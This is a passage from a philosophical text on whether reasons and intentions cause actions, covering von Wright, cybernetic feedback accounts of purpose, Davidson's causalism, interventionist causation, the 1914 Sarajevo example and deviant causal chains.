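Causalists will take up this dependence. Von Wright says that the effect of Anna's reasons on her is the same, in physical terms, as the process that sets off the nerve impulses. It is then hard to see why we should not say that her reasons caused her arm to move. He answers that we identify reasons and brain states in different ways. But lightning was always an electrical discharge, even though people could recognise it long before anyone knew that. Hatziioannou, who is sympathetic to much of von Wright's theory, also concludes that it fails to solve the problem of congruence.

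A further difficulty is that the definition of a cause allows an effect to come before its cause. Certain nerve events normally happen just before an arm rises, so Anna can make sure that these events occurred a moment ago by raising her arm. If p is a cause of q whenever we could bring about q by doing p, the rising of her arm causes the earlier nerve events. Von Wright accepted in 1971 that this is causation from the present to the past, but it seems more reasonable to change the definition. If we raise Anna's arm with a pulley, the usual nerve events don't occur beforehand, which suggests that the rising of an arm does not cause them. Woodward's version of the theory uses this sort of test.

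Von Wright agrees with Descartes that animals are machines, in the sense that any explanation of what they do must treat it as a reaction to stimuli from inside or outside their bodies. Human beings, he adds, are even more like machines because their machinery is more complex, and he does not claim that they escape the laws of nature. He thinks they are free because we can also understand them as persons who act for reasons. Acting for reasons, in his view, requires more language and self-reflection than animals have. Still, he allows that animals aim at things. A cat that stalks a mouse is after something, even if it has no reasons in von Wright's sense. Some goal-directed behaviour must therefore have an explanation that does not mention reasons.

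### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering reports in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the present state and a desired one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth set out this idea in a short paper that helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

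Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, consider only what goes into an object and what comes out, and leave aside what it is made of. They define behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.

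They think that only some machines have a purpose of their own. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun has no purpose of its own either, since one can fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target, however, is purposeful in itself, because signals from the target control its course.

Such a torpedo works by negative feedback, in which the difference between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next, so as to reduce that difference. A thermostat is a more familiar example. Suppose Anna sets one to keep her room at about 20°C:

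1. The room cools to 19°C, and a metal strip in the thermostat bends until it closes an electrical circuit.
2. The current switches on the heater.
3. The heater warms the room.
4. At 21°C the strip has bent back far enough to open the circuit.
5. The heater goes off, the room begins to cool, and the process starts again.

Each step causes the next in the ordinary way. The strip responds only to the current temperature, not to a temperature of 20°C later this evening.

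Not every feedback system reaches its goal. Suppose a torpedo is pointing 20° to the right of its target, and each correction turns it back by k times its current error. The remaining error is (1 − k) times the old one. A negative error means the torpedo is now pointing to the left of the target.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20° | 20° |
| After one correction | 10° | −30° |
| After two | 5° | 45° |
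| After three | 2.5° | −67.5° |

If k is between 0 and 2, the error shrinks towards zero. If k is above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the one before. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that fails in this way, and compare it with patients with a disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient tries to bring a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

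Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish systems that predict from those that do not. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. To hit a moving target with a stone, one has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. They suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly in their ability to make more complicated predictions.

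Rosenblueth and colleagues use "teleological" behaviour (behaviour for the sake of a goal) to mean behaviour controlled by negative feedback, and they say such behaviour is fully compatible with determinism. Like Hempel and Oppenheim, they do not claim that a future goal influences what happens now.

Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, thinks linear causation, in which causes precede their effects, does not apply to systems with negative feedback. He is right that it is misleading to say a thermostat merely reacts to temperature, since the heater it controls also changes the temperature. But the feedback loop is an ordinary series of causes and effects if we give each event its time. The cold at seven o'clock switches on the heater, and the heater makes the room warmer at ten past.

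### Does a thermostat have a goal?

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the American philosopher Richard Taylor attacks the 1943 paper's definitions. He points out that if behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, an object that stays still while others move around it is behaving. He also complains that the paper never explains what a "correlation" is. In the usual sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, so a stone that rolls down a hill and comes to rest against a fence has reached a definite correlation with the fence.

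The rest of the 1943 classification excludes the stone. The stone supplies no energy of its own, so its behaviour is not active, and no signal from the fence corrects its course. For the same reasons, the classification excludes a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after we push it aside. These replies work, but they depend on energy and feedback, and very little on the definition of a goal.

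Richard Taylor also argued that it is hard to say what a lifeless object's goal is without relying on our own purposes. We say, for example, that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20°C. But if someone holds a candle under the metal strip, the heater stays off while the room gets colder. Keeping the strip at 20°C fits the machine's behaviour better as a goal than keeping the room at 20°C. We mention the room because we bought the thermostat to control the room's temperature. If a candle misled Anna about how warm the room was, she would turn the heating back on once she noticed, because she wanted the room itself to be warm.

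In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor's objections, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him over. They ask whether it would make an important difference to our analysis of the car's behaviour if a machine rather than a person were steering. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to predict where the car will go next. But a driver could have many reasons for following the man, and would behave differently if she found out that he was not who she thought he was. Taylor answered that behaviour is purposeful only if it results from a desire and a belief, though the person may never have thought about the belief. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had given the chair no thought.

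This is close to the causalism that C. J. Ducasse, one of its first modern defenders, put forward in 1925. Taylor's objection to the feedback account does not help von Wright, because one can deny that thermostats have purposes and still think that human purposes are causes.

In *Explanation and Understanding*, von Wright calls explanations of feedback systems "quasi-teleological". The statement that a heater comes on in order to keep the room warm is a causal explanation in teleological language, and it is correct only if the heater actually warms the room. He contrasts this with the statement that a man runs in order to catch a train. That explanation is correct even if the train has already left, because the man believed that he had to run to catch it.

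The contrast is less sharp than it looks. A torpedo that follows sound may turn towards a decoy and away from a ship, and we can still explain the turn by saying that the torpedo was seeking a ship. Here, too, the explanation is correct even though the behaviour did not serve the goal. Von Wright would probably reply that the explanation still depends on a causal law connecting the sound that reaches the torpedo with the movement of its rudder, and no doubt it does. But then the difference between the torpedo and the running man is that no law connects the man's belief and intention with his running. Von Wright's argument for that was that intention and action are logically connected, a claim he had already had to qualify because of the assassin.

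### Behaviour that occurs because of what it leads to

Other philosophers tried to define goal-directed behaviour without requiring feedback or reasons. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor proposed in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that a system has a goal G if its behaviour follows a law that the system does B whenever its situation makes B necessary for G. "The heater comes on whenever the room needs heat to stay at 20°C" is roughly a law of this kind. Such a law does not imply that the future affects the present, since the room's need for heat is a fact about the room now.

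Charles Taylor's main question was whether these laws are basic. In the thermostat they are not, because the wiring and the bending of the strip explain why the heater follows the law. He thought there might be no such mechanism behind the behaviour of people and animals, and that only research could settle the matter. For von Wright, explanations by reasons still hold even if every movement of the body has a complete physical explanation, whereas Charles Taylor thought a good enough physiology could show that the laws about goals are not basic.

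Like the practical inference, his law has trouble with goals that one can reach in several ways, such as airing a room with two windows. The American philosopher Larry Wright avoided this problem in *Teleological Explanations* (1976) by asking only what behaviour tends to produce. In outline, B occurs for the sake of G if two conditions hold:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

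Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, attributes this formula to both philosophers, but calls Wright's account of function "causal". The second condition excludes lucky accidents. If a dog knocks the window open with its tail, this tends to air the room, but the dog did not do it for that reason. If the dog has learned that pushing the window with its nose lets in fresh air, and now pushes it because this has worked before, both conditions hold.

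The formula also fits Aristotle's example of teeth. Sharp front teeth tend to help an animal bite, and animals have them now because ancestors with sharp teeth ate better and left more offspring. Aristotle was right that luck does not explain why teeth regularly suit an animal's diet, but natural selection can explain it through efficient causes alone. In both examples, the useful effects of earlier cases of the same kind explain the present case.

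People often act without such a history. Anna may open a window in a rented flat by pulling a lever she has never seen before. Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, denies that intentional human action fits the formula, and adds that the formula cannot account for behaviour aimed at impossible goals, such as an alchemist heating mercury to turn it into gold. Heating mercury does not tend to produce gold, so by the first condition the alchemist is not heating it for the sake of gold, although that is what he is doing.

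The obvious repair is to say that he heats the mercury because he *believes* that this will produce gold. The same repair works for Anna and the lever, and it explains why the man ran for a train that had already left. The word "because" then connects what someone believes and wants with what she does. Ducasse and Richard Taylor regard this as a causal connection like any other. Von Wright accepts the repaired explanation but denies that the connection is causal.

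## Do Davidson and later causal philosophers answer von Wright?

Donald Davidson gave a causalist reply to earlier versions of von Wright's argument in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), eight years before von Wright published his own version in 1971. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers were then convinced that reasons could not be causes. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone else to overturn this consensus, and people now often treat causalism as an obvious truth.

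### What does "because" add?

Davidson begins with what he calls a primary reason, a pair of attitudes in which the agent favours actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. The favourable attitude may be a desire, a moral view, a lifelong taste or a passing fancy. Anna's primary reason for opening the window is that she wants to air the room and believes that opening the window will do it.

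Someone can have a primary reason for an action and do it without doing it for that reason. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, thinks that exercise will help, and exercises. He may still be exercising only because he likes the company at the gym. Davidson asks what we add when we say that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight. He answers that the reason caused the action, and he challenges anyone who rejects this answer to give a better one.

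Davidson agrees that reasons show what made an action sensible. But reasons on which the agent did not act do this too, so it isn't enough to reply that a reason explains an action in this way. In one of his examples, I poison Charles, whom I want to save from pain and also want out of the way. Each wish makes sense of what I do, but I may be mistaken about which one moved me, so there seems to be a fact about which one did.

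Von Wright denied that there was any such fact in the case of the shy man who turned down a party. But if the host rings back to say that the guest the man fears isn't coming, and the man then finds that he can move his other engagement, we will conclude that fear was keeping him away. Von Wright can accept this conclusion, since what the man does later is part of the story about him, and Hatziioannou thinks that von Wright's theory answers the challenge satisfactorily. Still, the phone call is informative only because it removes one reason and leaves the other in place. Experimenters do the same to find out which of two factors makes a difference, and a causalist will ask why we shouldn't call the factor that makes the difference a cause.

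### One event, several descriptions

Davidson's reply to the logical connection argument depends on the view that whether one event caused another does not depend on how we describe them, although whether a reason explains an action does. Suppose I flip a switch, turn on the light, illuminate the room and alert a burglar I didn't know was there. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. My wish for light explains why I flipped the switch but not why I alerted the burglar.

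A conceptual link between two descriptions therefore does not rule out a causal link between the events they describe. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true if the fire had a cause, but its triviality doesn't show that the fire had no cause. Raatikainen's example is that overexposure to the sun causes sunstroke. Similarly, we call a burn "sunburn" only if the sun caused it, but nobody infers from this that the sun does not burn people. If we instead describe the burn as red and blistered skin, we have to discover its connection with the sun.

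This seems decisive against Melden, who argued only about how we identify intentions. Von Wright made the stronger claim that a person with the intention, the belief and the opportunity must set herself to act. Davidson had already considered a similar claim. Suppose that wanting to turn on the light simply meant being disposed to do whatever one thinks will turn it on. The want would then entail the action, just as "this lump is soluble, and someone put it in water" entails "it dissolved". We learn little from being told that the lump is soluble, but a chemist can describe its crystal structure instead, and only experiments could connect that structure with dissolving. Davidson adds that wants are not mere dispositions of this kind, because they also show themselves in feelings and in other actions.

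The reply works only if the cause has a second description, as the soluble lump does. Von Wright doubted that an intention is a state or event behind the behaviour, and if he was right, there is nothing to redescribe. Davidson at first held a similar view. In 1963 he argued that "the intention with which James went to church" does not refer to a state or event, and only describes James's action more fully. He took the causes of action to be wants and beliefs, or events such as a driver noticing that his turning is coming up. Davidson later came to think that the notion of intending is basic. But his earlier view shows that von Wright could be right about intentions and still be wrong about causalism, unless wants and beliefs are not states of a person either.

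### Laws, but no laws of reasons

Davidson agreed with von Wright that causation involves laws, and that we can't turn our rough generalisations about reasons into laws that let us predict accurately. A person usually has several reasons for and against what she does, and a generalisation based on one of them leaves out how she weighs it against the others.

To hold both views, Davidson distinguished two things that "causation involves laws" might mean:

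- If A caused B, then a law connects events of the kinds we mention when we call them "A" and "B".
- If A caused B, then a law connects the two events under some description, which we may not know.

He accepted only the second. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13, and Davidson thinks it only slightly less ridiculous to look for one connecting hurricanes with catastrophes. Likewise, the law that covers Anna's action may be stated without referring to wishes or windows.

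In later work he drew a conclusion about mind and body from this. Applied to Anna, the argument runs:

1. Anna's coming to want fresh air causes her body to move.
2. If one event causes another, a strict law connects them under some description.
3. No strict law describes events in psychological terms.
4. So the law must describe Anna's coming to want fresh air in physical terms, which means that it is also a physical event.

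Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event that interacts with physical events is physical, and anomalous because no strict laws hold for mental events described as mental.

The newspaper example also suggests an objection. The hurricane did not cause the catastrophe by being on page 5. If the only law that covers Anna's action is about nerve cells, perhaps the fact that she wanted *fresh air* is just as irrelevant. Along these lines, Hatziioannou questions whether Davidson can justify the claim that reasons are causally relevant, and concludes that saying a reason caused an action adds nothing to an explanation by reasons. Keil, in *Making Something Happen*, doubts the laws themselves, claiming that nobody has ever produced a strict law of the kind Davidson needs, one that specifies without exception which events follow which.

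### Causes as what an intervention could change

Both objections arise because Davidson ties causation to laws. Woodward's interventionist theory does not, and Raatikainen calls it a direct heir of von Wright's own view that a cause is something by which we could bring about its effect. Roughly, X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Woodward defines an intervention by four conditions. For Anna's intention and the opening of the window, they are:

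1. The intervention changes what Anna intends.
2. While it is at work, nothing else determines whether she has the intention.
3. It affects the window, if at all, only through her intention.
4. It is not correlated with other causes that affect the window by a different route.

Suppose a neighbour phones Anna at eight and convinces her that there is too much pollen to air the room. If she then leaves the window shut, when she would otherwise have opened it, her intention made a difference. If the neighbour had also nailed the window shut, we would learn nothing, because the third condition would not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process from outside, with no essential connection to human beings, so a smell of smoke from the street could also be the intervention.

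This definition uses causal words such as "changes" and "affects", so someone with no idea of causation couldn't learn from it what causation is. Raatikainen doesn't think this makes it viciously circular, because we use some causal relations to find out about others. As Keil emphasises, Davidson tried to explain action in terms of causation, while von Wright explained causation in terms of action. Davidson never discussed this conflict. The change from von Wright's version matters here because, if natural events can be interventions, we can define causation without mentioning action, and causalists can use the concept to explain action without going in a circle.

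The theory also improves on the simplest test, which asks whether the effect would have happened without the cause. Suppose Anna's flatmate would have opened the window if she hadn't. The window would have opened anyway, but we still want to say that Anna's intention caused it to open. An interventionist assumes that the flatmate stays in his chair, as he actually did, and asks what would have happened if Anna's intention alone had been different. The man with the secret injection does not pass this test, because the injection was actually at work.

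None of this requires a law about people who want fresh air. Raatikainen allows that regularities of some sort probably lie behind the facts about what Anna would have done, but they need not connect intentions with actions. It also becomes easier to answer the worry about whether the content of her wish matters. It does matter, because she would have kept the window shut if she had wanted quiet instead of fresh air, whereas the catastrophe would have been the same if the newspaper had reported the hurricane on page 6.

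Von Wright sometimes came close to this position. In a passage that Keil quotes, he says that cause and effect are connected only by the fact that the effect would not have happened without the cause: "The 'causal glue' is the truth of the counterfactual statement". (A counterfactual statement says what would have happened if things had been different.) Keil asks why von Wright did not start from such statements and leave laws aside. Another problem is that defining a cause by what we could bring about tells us only about kinds of events. Open windows can cool rooms, but Anna's room may have cooled tonight because the boiler broke down. The definition is therefore not enough for historians, who usually want to know what caused a particular event.

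### The shots at Sarajevo

On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Within six weeks, most of the great powers of Europe were at war. Mircea Flonta discusses von Wright's treatment of this case in his introduction to *Explicaţie şi înţelegere*, the Romanian translation of von Wright's 1971 book. Von Wright thought it legitimate to call the shots a cause of the war, as long as we do not mean a cause in Hume's sense. The shots were not sufficient for a war, but they created a new situation that gave governments the basis for practical inferences they could not have made before.

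A simplified version of three steps shows how this reading compares with an interventionist one:

| Action | Practical inference | What would have made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum (23 July) | Its leaders intend to keep their power in the Balkans, and think that after the murder they cannot do so unless they humble Serbia | If Princip had missed, they would not have sent it that month |
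| Russia orders general mobilisation (30 July) | Its leaders intend to protect Serbia, and think that they cannot do so unless they mobilise | If Austria-Hungary had accepted Serbia's reply, they would not have mobilised |
| Germany declares war on Russia (1 August) | Its leaders intend to win a war on two fronts, and think that they cannot do so if they let Russia get ready | If Russia had stopped mobilising, they would not have declared war that day |

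Historians could dispute any of these entries, but the two readings are compatible. The practical inferences show why each step seemed necessary to the people who took it, and the last column shows what each step depended on. Raatikainen finds it hard to see why the explanation could not be causal. If a king declares war because he believes, perhaps wrongly, that his neighbour is planning an invasion, and would not have declared it otherwise, his belief was a cause of the war.

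In another of von Wright's examples, Poland prospered under Casimir the Great in the fourteenth century, after persecution had driven many Jews out of Germany. Von Wright allows that a historian may rightly say Poland would not have flourished as it did without the persecution, but he denies that the connection is causal in the strict sense, because people's motives rather than a law link the two events. Interventionists would say that he has granted everything causation requires. Their view seems better, since few philosophers still think that every causal explanation needs a law connecting the kinds of events it mentions.

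It is much harder to know what would have happened in 1914 than to know what Anna would have done. If Princip had missed, another crisis might have led to war in 1915. Specifying the contrast helps here, because the shots may explain why war came that summer rather than later without explaining why Europe did not stay at peace for another generation. Raatikainen reports that philosophers increasingly think causal claims involve such contrasts, even when nobody states them.

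We also have to choose among the many things without which the war would not have happened. Hanssen (2025), in *Applying Alex Broadbent's Reverse Counterfactual Theory to the Outbreak of World War I*, reverses the usual test by checking whether the supposed cause would have been absent if the effect had been absent. On this test, Hanssen identifies Russia's mobilisation as the pivotal cause of Germany's declaration of war. The archduke's murder would presumably not pass, because it would still have happened if Germany had decided against war five weeks later.

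### Can intention and action vary separately?

Von Wright's point about logical independence applies in a new form even if causation needs no laws. We can use interventions to test whether one thing causes another only if the two can vary separately, which rules out pairs such as being a bachelor and being unmarried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a section on supposed causes that nobody could manipulate for logical or conceptual reasons. If intention and action are conceptually connected, intentions may be among these.

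Von Wright's practical inference starts from Anna's intention to air the room, and this can vary separately from her opening the window:

| | She opens the window on purpose | She does not open it |
|---|---|---|
| She intends to air the room | She airs it as planned | Someone has nailed the window shut |
| She does not intend to air the room | She wants to hear a band in the street | She sees no reason to open it |

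Von Wright was troubled by a more specific case, in which someone like the assassin has the intention and the opportunity but does not even try. He conceded that this was possible, and Schumann denies it, but interventionists don't need such a case. To stop Anna from acting while her intention stays the same, someone would have to lock the window or give her a drug that keeps her from trying. Both are hindrances, for which the practical inference already makes an exception. Interventionists can therefore carry out their test even if Schumann is right about the word "intend".

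Anna's intention to open the window is a harder case, because without it her movement would not be the action of opening the window for a purpose. Causalists therefore have to choose a different effect, such as the movement of her arm, which a pulley could produce without any intention. Von Wright would object that this changes the question from why she acted to why her arm moved.

The sunburn example suggests a reply. Nobody can produce sunburn without the sun, but an experimenter can find out that the sun causes the skin damage by producing similar damage with a lamp or preventing it with a hat. The word "sunburn" describes the damage by its cause, and "opening the window on purpose" may similarly describe a movement by its cause. The comparison doesn't prove that it does. But if causalism is true, we should expect a conceptual link of this sort, so finding one is no evidence against causalism.

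It is also hard in practice to change an intention without changing anything else that matters. If we tell Anna that her guests have cancelled, she may drop her plan to air the room, but she may also go to bed early, and then she would have left the window alone even if she had kept the plan. If having a reason is a "global" fact about a person, as von Wright holds, such side effects are probably common. Medical researchers face the same problem because drugs rarely have only one effect. One remedy is to produce the same change by several means. If Anna leaves the window shut after hearing about pollen, after hearing about smoke and after her guests cancel, but opens it whenever she keeps her plan, side effects probably don't explain the whole pattern.

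The method works less well when the intention does not exist before the action, as when someone suddenly reaches up to scratch her ear. We usually have no evidence of her intention apart from what she does, so we can't check whether changing the intention would have made a difference. Von Wright's claim that we find out about intentions by understanding behaviour is most convincing here. A causalist can only argue that unplanned actions are probably like planned ones.

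### Martin's criticism and von Wright's later views

In *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding*, Rex Martin argues against von Wright that the practical inference is itself a causal principle, and that it is lawlike though not a general law. It is lawlike because we can revise it when experience doesn't match what it leads us to expect. For example, if people who seemed to have the intention and the belief regularly failed to act, we might add a further condition to the inference.

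Not every revision depends on experience, however. Von Wright thought about possible cases and then added his clauses about forgetting the time and being prevented, which may only spell out what we already meant. But we can't learn by reflection alone how often people carry out their plans. Martin therefore seems right about the inference when we use it to predict what people will do, but his claim is less clear when we use it to make sense of something they have done.

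Martin wants to keep this second use, which he calls "understanding explanation". He requires the intention, the belief and the action to fit together intelligibly, as well as to have the form of a practical inference. This would exclude the case of the woman who covers herself with mud to visit Venus, since most of us can't see why anybody would think mud could take her there.

Von Wright changed his view too. Flonta reports that he later thought he had exaggerated in making the practical inference the counterpart, in history and the social sciences, of the covering-law model. Some explanations in these fields, such as an explanation of why prices rose, may not explain anybody's action. Some explanations of actions do not follow the inference's pattern, and some actions do not arise from the agent's intention. He still thought the inference was central to explaining action.

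Von Wright also came to give more weight to rules and institutions, which he thought play a role in the study of society similar to that of laws in the study of nature. To explain why a person puts a cross on a piece of paper and drops it into a box, we have to mention elections, and a complete account of her nervous system could not replace that explanation. Flonta describes his view that the same economic laws can have very different effects in societies with different institutions. But rules affect what people do only if people know them and care about them. If changing what someone knows about the voting rules would change where she puts her cross, an interventionist will count her knowledge as one of the causes.

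### The defence of anti-causalism

Some philosophers still think Davidson won too easily. His 1963 paper opens with a single list of opponents, which includes most of the books in a philosophical psychology series to which Melden had contributed (Davidson later called them "small red books"). In *One Fell Swoop*, Sandis (2015) argues that these writers disagreed with one another more than Davidson suggested. They were all suspicious of attempts to explain human minds and actions on the model of natural science. Sandis grants that Davidson had an important insight, which came from Hempel. As Hatziioannou explains, Hempel had already objected to Dray that showing an action to be reasonable does not show why the agent did it. But Sandis thinks Davidson's attack damaged the philosophy of action by glossing over important distinctions.

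Someone could accept that reasons are causes but deny that we explain an action by citing its cause. If a friend asks why Anna opened the window and we answer that the room was stuffy, he may be satisfied because he sees the point of what she did, without thinking about causes. This account describes many conversations well, but it is less convincing when Anna had two reasons and he wants to know which of them moved her, because an answer that only shows the point of the action would fit both.

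Schumann points out that expressing an intention commits a person to acting on it. The sunburn example has no counterpart to this, since we can't criticise the sun for failing to burn anybody. But a promise also commits a person to doing something, and the promise may well be among the causes of her doing it. So the fact that intentions commit us does not prevent them from being causes.

Frederick Stoutland, a former student of von Wright's, was more conciliatory. Sandis reports that in 1999 Stoutland attributed much of the debate between von Wright and Davidson to conceptual and terminological muddles. This fits von Wright's later willingness to call reasons "causes". If a cause is whatever an intervention could use to change an effect, many of the intentions von Wright described were causes. But part of the dispute is substantive, because if an intention is only a place in a story about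 the agent, it is unclear what an intervention would change.

Davidson called the condition that the reason must cause the action only "the basic move", not a full account of acting for a reason, since a wish can accidentally cause the very movement the person wanted to make.

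## Why is being caused by an intention not enough for action?

Davidson's *Freedom to Act* (1973) contains the best-known example of such an accident. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens, and the other man falls. The climber's reason for letting go caused his hand to open, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

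The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm had published a similar case in 1966. A man wants to kill his uncle and inherit a fortune. The thought agitates him so much that he drives badly and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His desire to kill his uncle caused the death, but he killed him by accident.

Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains, and they are counterexamples to the simplest version of causalism. Brewer says that his climber's letting go depends on her having a desire and a belief, but that it is causally irrelevant that they give her a reason to let go.

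Requiring an intention instead of a mere want doesn't exclude such cases. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that we can change the story so that the climber first forms the intention to let go now, and the intention unnerves him before he can carry it out. Davidson thinks it also won't help to require that the climber's want and belief first cause a further want, to loosen his hold, because we would still have to say how the further want made his hand open.

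The climber is also a problem for von Wright. Suppose he intends to be rid of the weight and believes that he must let go. According to von Wright's practical inference, he then sets himself to let go. Von Wright can reply that this climber did not, since his hand merely opened. But the premises are the same whether he sets himself to open his hand or it just opens. To tell which happened, von Wright would look at what the climber says and does afterwards, such as grabbing at the rope in horror. That is a sensible way to find out whether he acted, but it doesn't explain what acting is.

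### Accidents inside and outside the body

In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses by a wide margin. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Davidson calls this causal chain external because it goes wrong in the outside world, whereas the climber's chain is internal.

Keil prefers John Bishop's distinction between basic and non-basic deviance to one based on whether the accident happens inside or outside the body. A basic action is one that a person performs without doing anything else in order to perform it, such as bending a finger. In non-basic deviance, the accident comes after the basic action. In basic deviance, it comes between the person's state of mind and the movement, so there may be no action at all. Keil reports an example of Ralf Stoecker's that shows why the body is not quite the right boundary.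 A man injects himself with a useless drug to cure his nausea, and he is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. The accident happens inside his body, but it resembles the stampede because he had already done something on purpose.

The gunman pulled the trigger intentionally, though he did not kill his victim intentionally. The climber did nothing intentionally. Keil classes the nephew with the gunman because the nephew was driving intentionally when he hit his uncle. This seems right if agitation only made the nephew drive too fast. If it made his hands jerk the wheel, then the swerve, like the opening of the climber's hand, was not an action.

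Many external cases have a fairly natural solution, which is to require that the result come about through the steps the agent had in mind. David Armstrong and Jerome Shaffer both proposed requirements of roughly this kind. The gunman planned to pull the trigger, fire a bullet and hit his victim, and the pigs were not part of that plan. Keil objects that events always depart a little from our plans, and that plans leave out most of the details. If the bullet clips a twig on its way to the victim, the man still kills him intentionally, but people will disagree about a bullet that bounces off two rocks and a church bell first. This may only mean that "intentionally" is vague, as most words are.

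Appealing to a plan helps less in the internal case, because the climber may have planned only that his hand should open, and it did. Davidson was unsure whether anyone could solve the external problem, but he thought the internal one was insurmountable.

Alvin Goldman proposed that wants and beliefs cause intentional actions in a characteristic way, and that neurophysiologists rather than philosophers should find out what it is. Keil replies that nothing need go wrong in the climber's body, since frightened people often lose their grip. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effects only in being unwanted, not in any chemical property.

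Keil is right that the word "normal" explains nothing here. But scientists could still investigate the difference if we described it in other terms. To return to sunburn, if a glass bottle focuses the sun's rays on a tent and sets it alight, the sun has caused the burns of the person inside, but she does not have sunburn, because in sunburn ultraviolet light damages the skin directly. We would like to give a similar explanation for the climber.

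Davidson despaired of specifying the right kind of causal chain. He thought that a complete account of it would amount to a law stating when people act, and he denied that there are strict psychological laws. He was still a causalist, and Keil defends his pessimism. Their position is consistent, since we can know that something has a certain kind of cause without being able to define the kind. It is also disappointing, because causalists had offered to explain what action is, and "caused in the right way" leaves unexplained what is missing in the climber's case.

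### A cause that lasts as long as the action

Juarrero thinks the difficulty comes from treating a cause as a push. Once a pool cue has struck the ball, it has no further influence on where the ball goes. If an intention worked like this, it would set the body moving and then have no further influence, and whatever happened next would be an effect of the intention, whether or not it suited the agent's purpose. According to Collier's review of her work, Juarrero thinks earlier theories must accept either that the will plays no essential part in what happens or that all sorts of unintended results count as willed.

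Juarrero draws on the philosopher Arthur Danto, who described action as bringing the world into line with our representations of it. Bringing something into line takes time and may require corrections along the way. Juarrero concludes that the cause of an action must persist after the action begins and direct the behaviour until the end. She also agrees with John Searle that the intention must be *in* the action, not a separate event before it.

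Suppose Anna is carrying a tray of full glasses to her guests. A glass starts to slide, so she tilts the tray. Someone has left a chair in the doorway, so she goes round it. She couldn't have planned these movements in the kitchen, but her intention to bring her guests their drinks helps explain both. The climber's hand doesn't adjust like this. If his companion found a ledge to stand on, the climber would no longer have any weight to get rid of, but his hand would go on trembling.

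This difference is real, but persistence alone does not explain it. The climber's wish may last as long as his trembling, and may even sustain it from moment to moment, but no process adjusts his movement to what he is trying to do.

We also cannot require guidance all the way to the result. A marksman who hits his target cannot steer the bullet after he has fired, just as Bennett's gunman could not steer the pigs. So guidance does not explain why only the marksman kills intentionally. A quick wink is also a problem, because it may be over before the person can correct it. Juarrero could say that the intention shapes such a movement in advance, or that the person is ready to correct it if she has time. The second suggestion is close to one Harry Frankfurt made in 1978.

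### The driver who leaves the wheel alone

Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity. The driver is content with its speed and direction and does nothing to change either. Frankfurt argued that the car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene, for example by braking if a child ran into the road.

According to Carter, Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when its course can be adjusted to compensate for interfering forces. This is close to negative feedback in the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. Frankfurt did not think that such adjustments were enough for action. The widening of our pupils as the light fades is purposive, but we do not guide it. For Frankfurt, an action is a purposive movement guided by the agent, not just by some mechanism inside him.

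The example fits Juarrero's claim that a cause need not exert force. While the car coasts, the driver's intention adds no force to its motion, yet it matters to where the car goes, since he would turn the wheel if the car drifted. But interventionists can say this too, because the intention makes a difference to what would happen under various conditions, whether or not those conditions arise.

Frankfurt himself meant his account as an alternative to causalism. He thought we should look at how a person is related to his movements while he makes them, not at what happened earlier. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews several theories based on his that aim to explain passive, automatic and habitual actions without treating psychological states as causes. It finds these theories problematic and instead recommends Frankfurt's other claim, that actions and mere movements are inherently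 different, together with Elizabeth Anscombe's approach to action.

A causalist will ask what it means for the driver, rather than some mechanism inside him, to guide the car. The obvious answer is that his intentions and perceptions control what he does, or would if necessary. This answer is causal, and it combines Frankfurt's idea of guidance with Davidson's requirement that reasons be causes.

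### Causalists who require guidance

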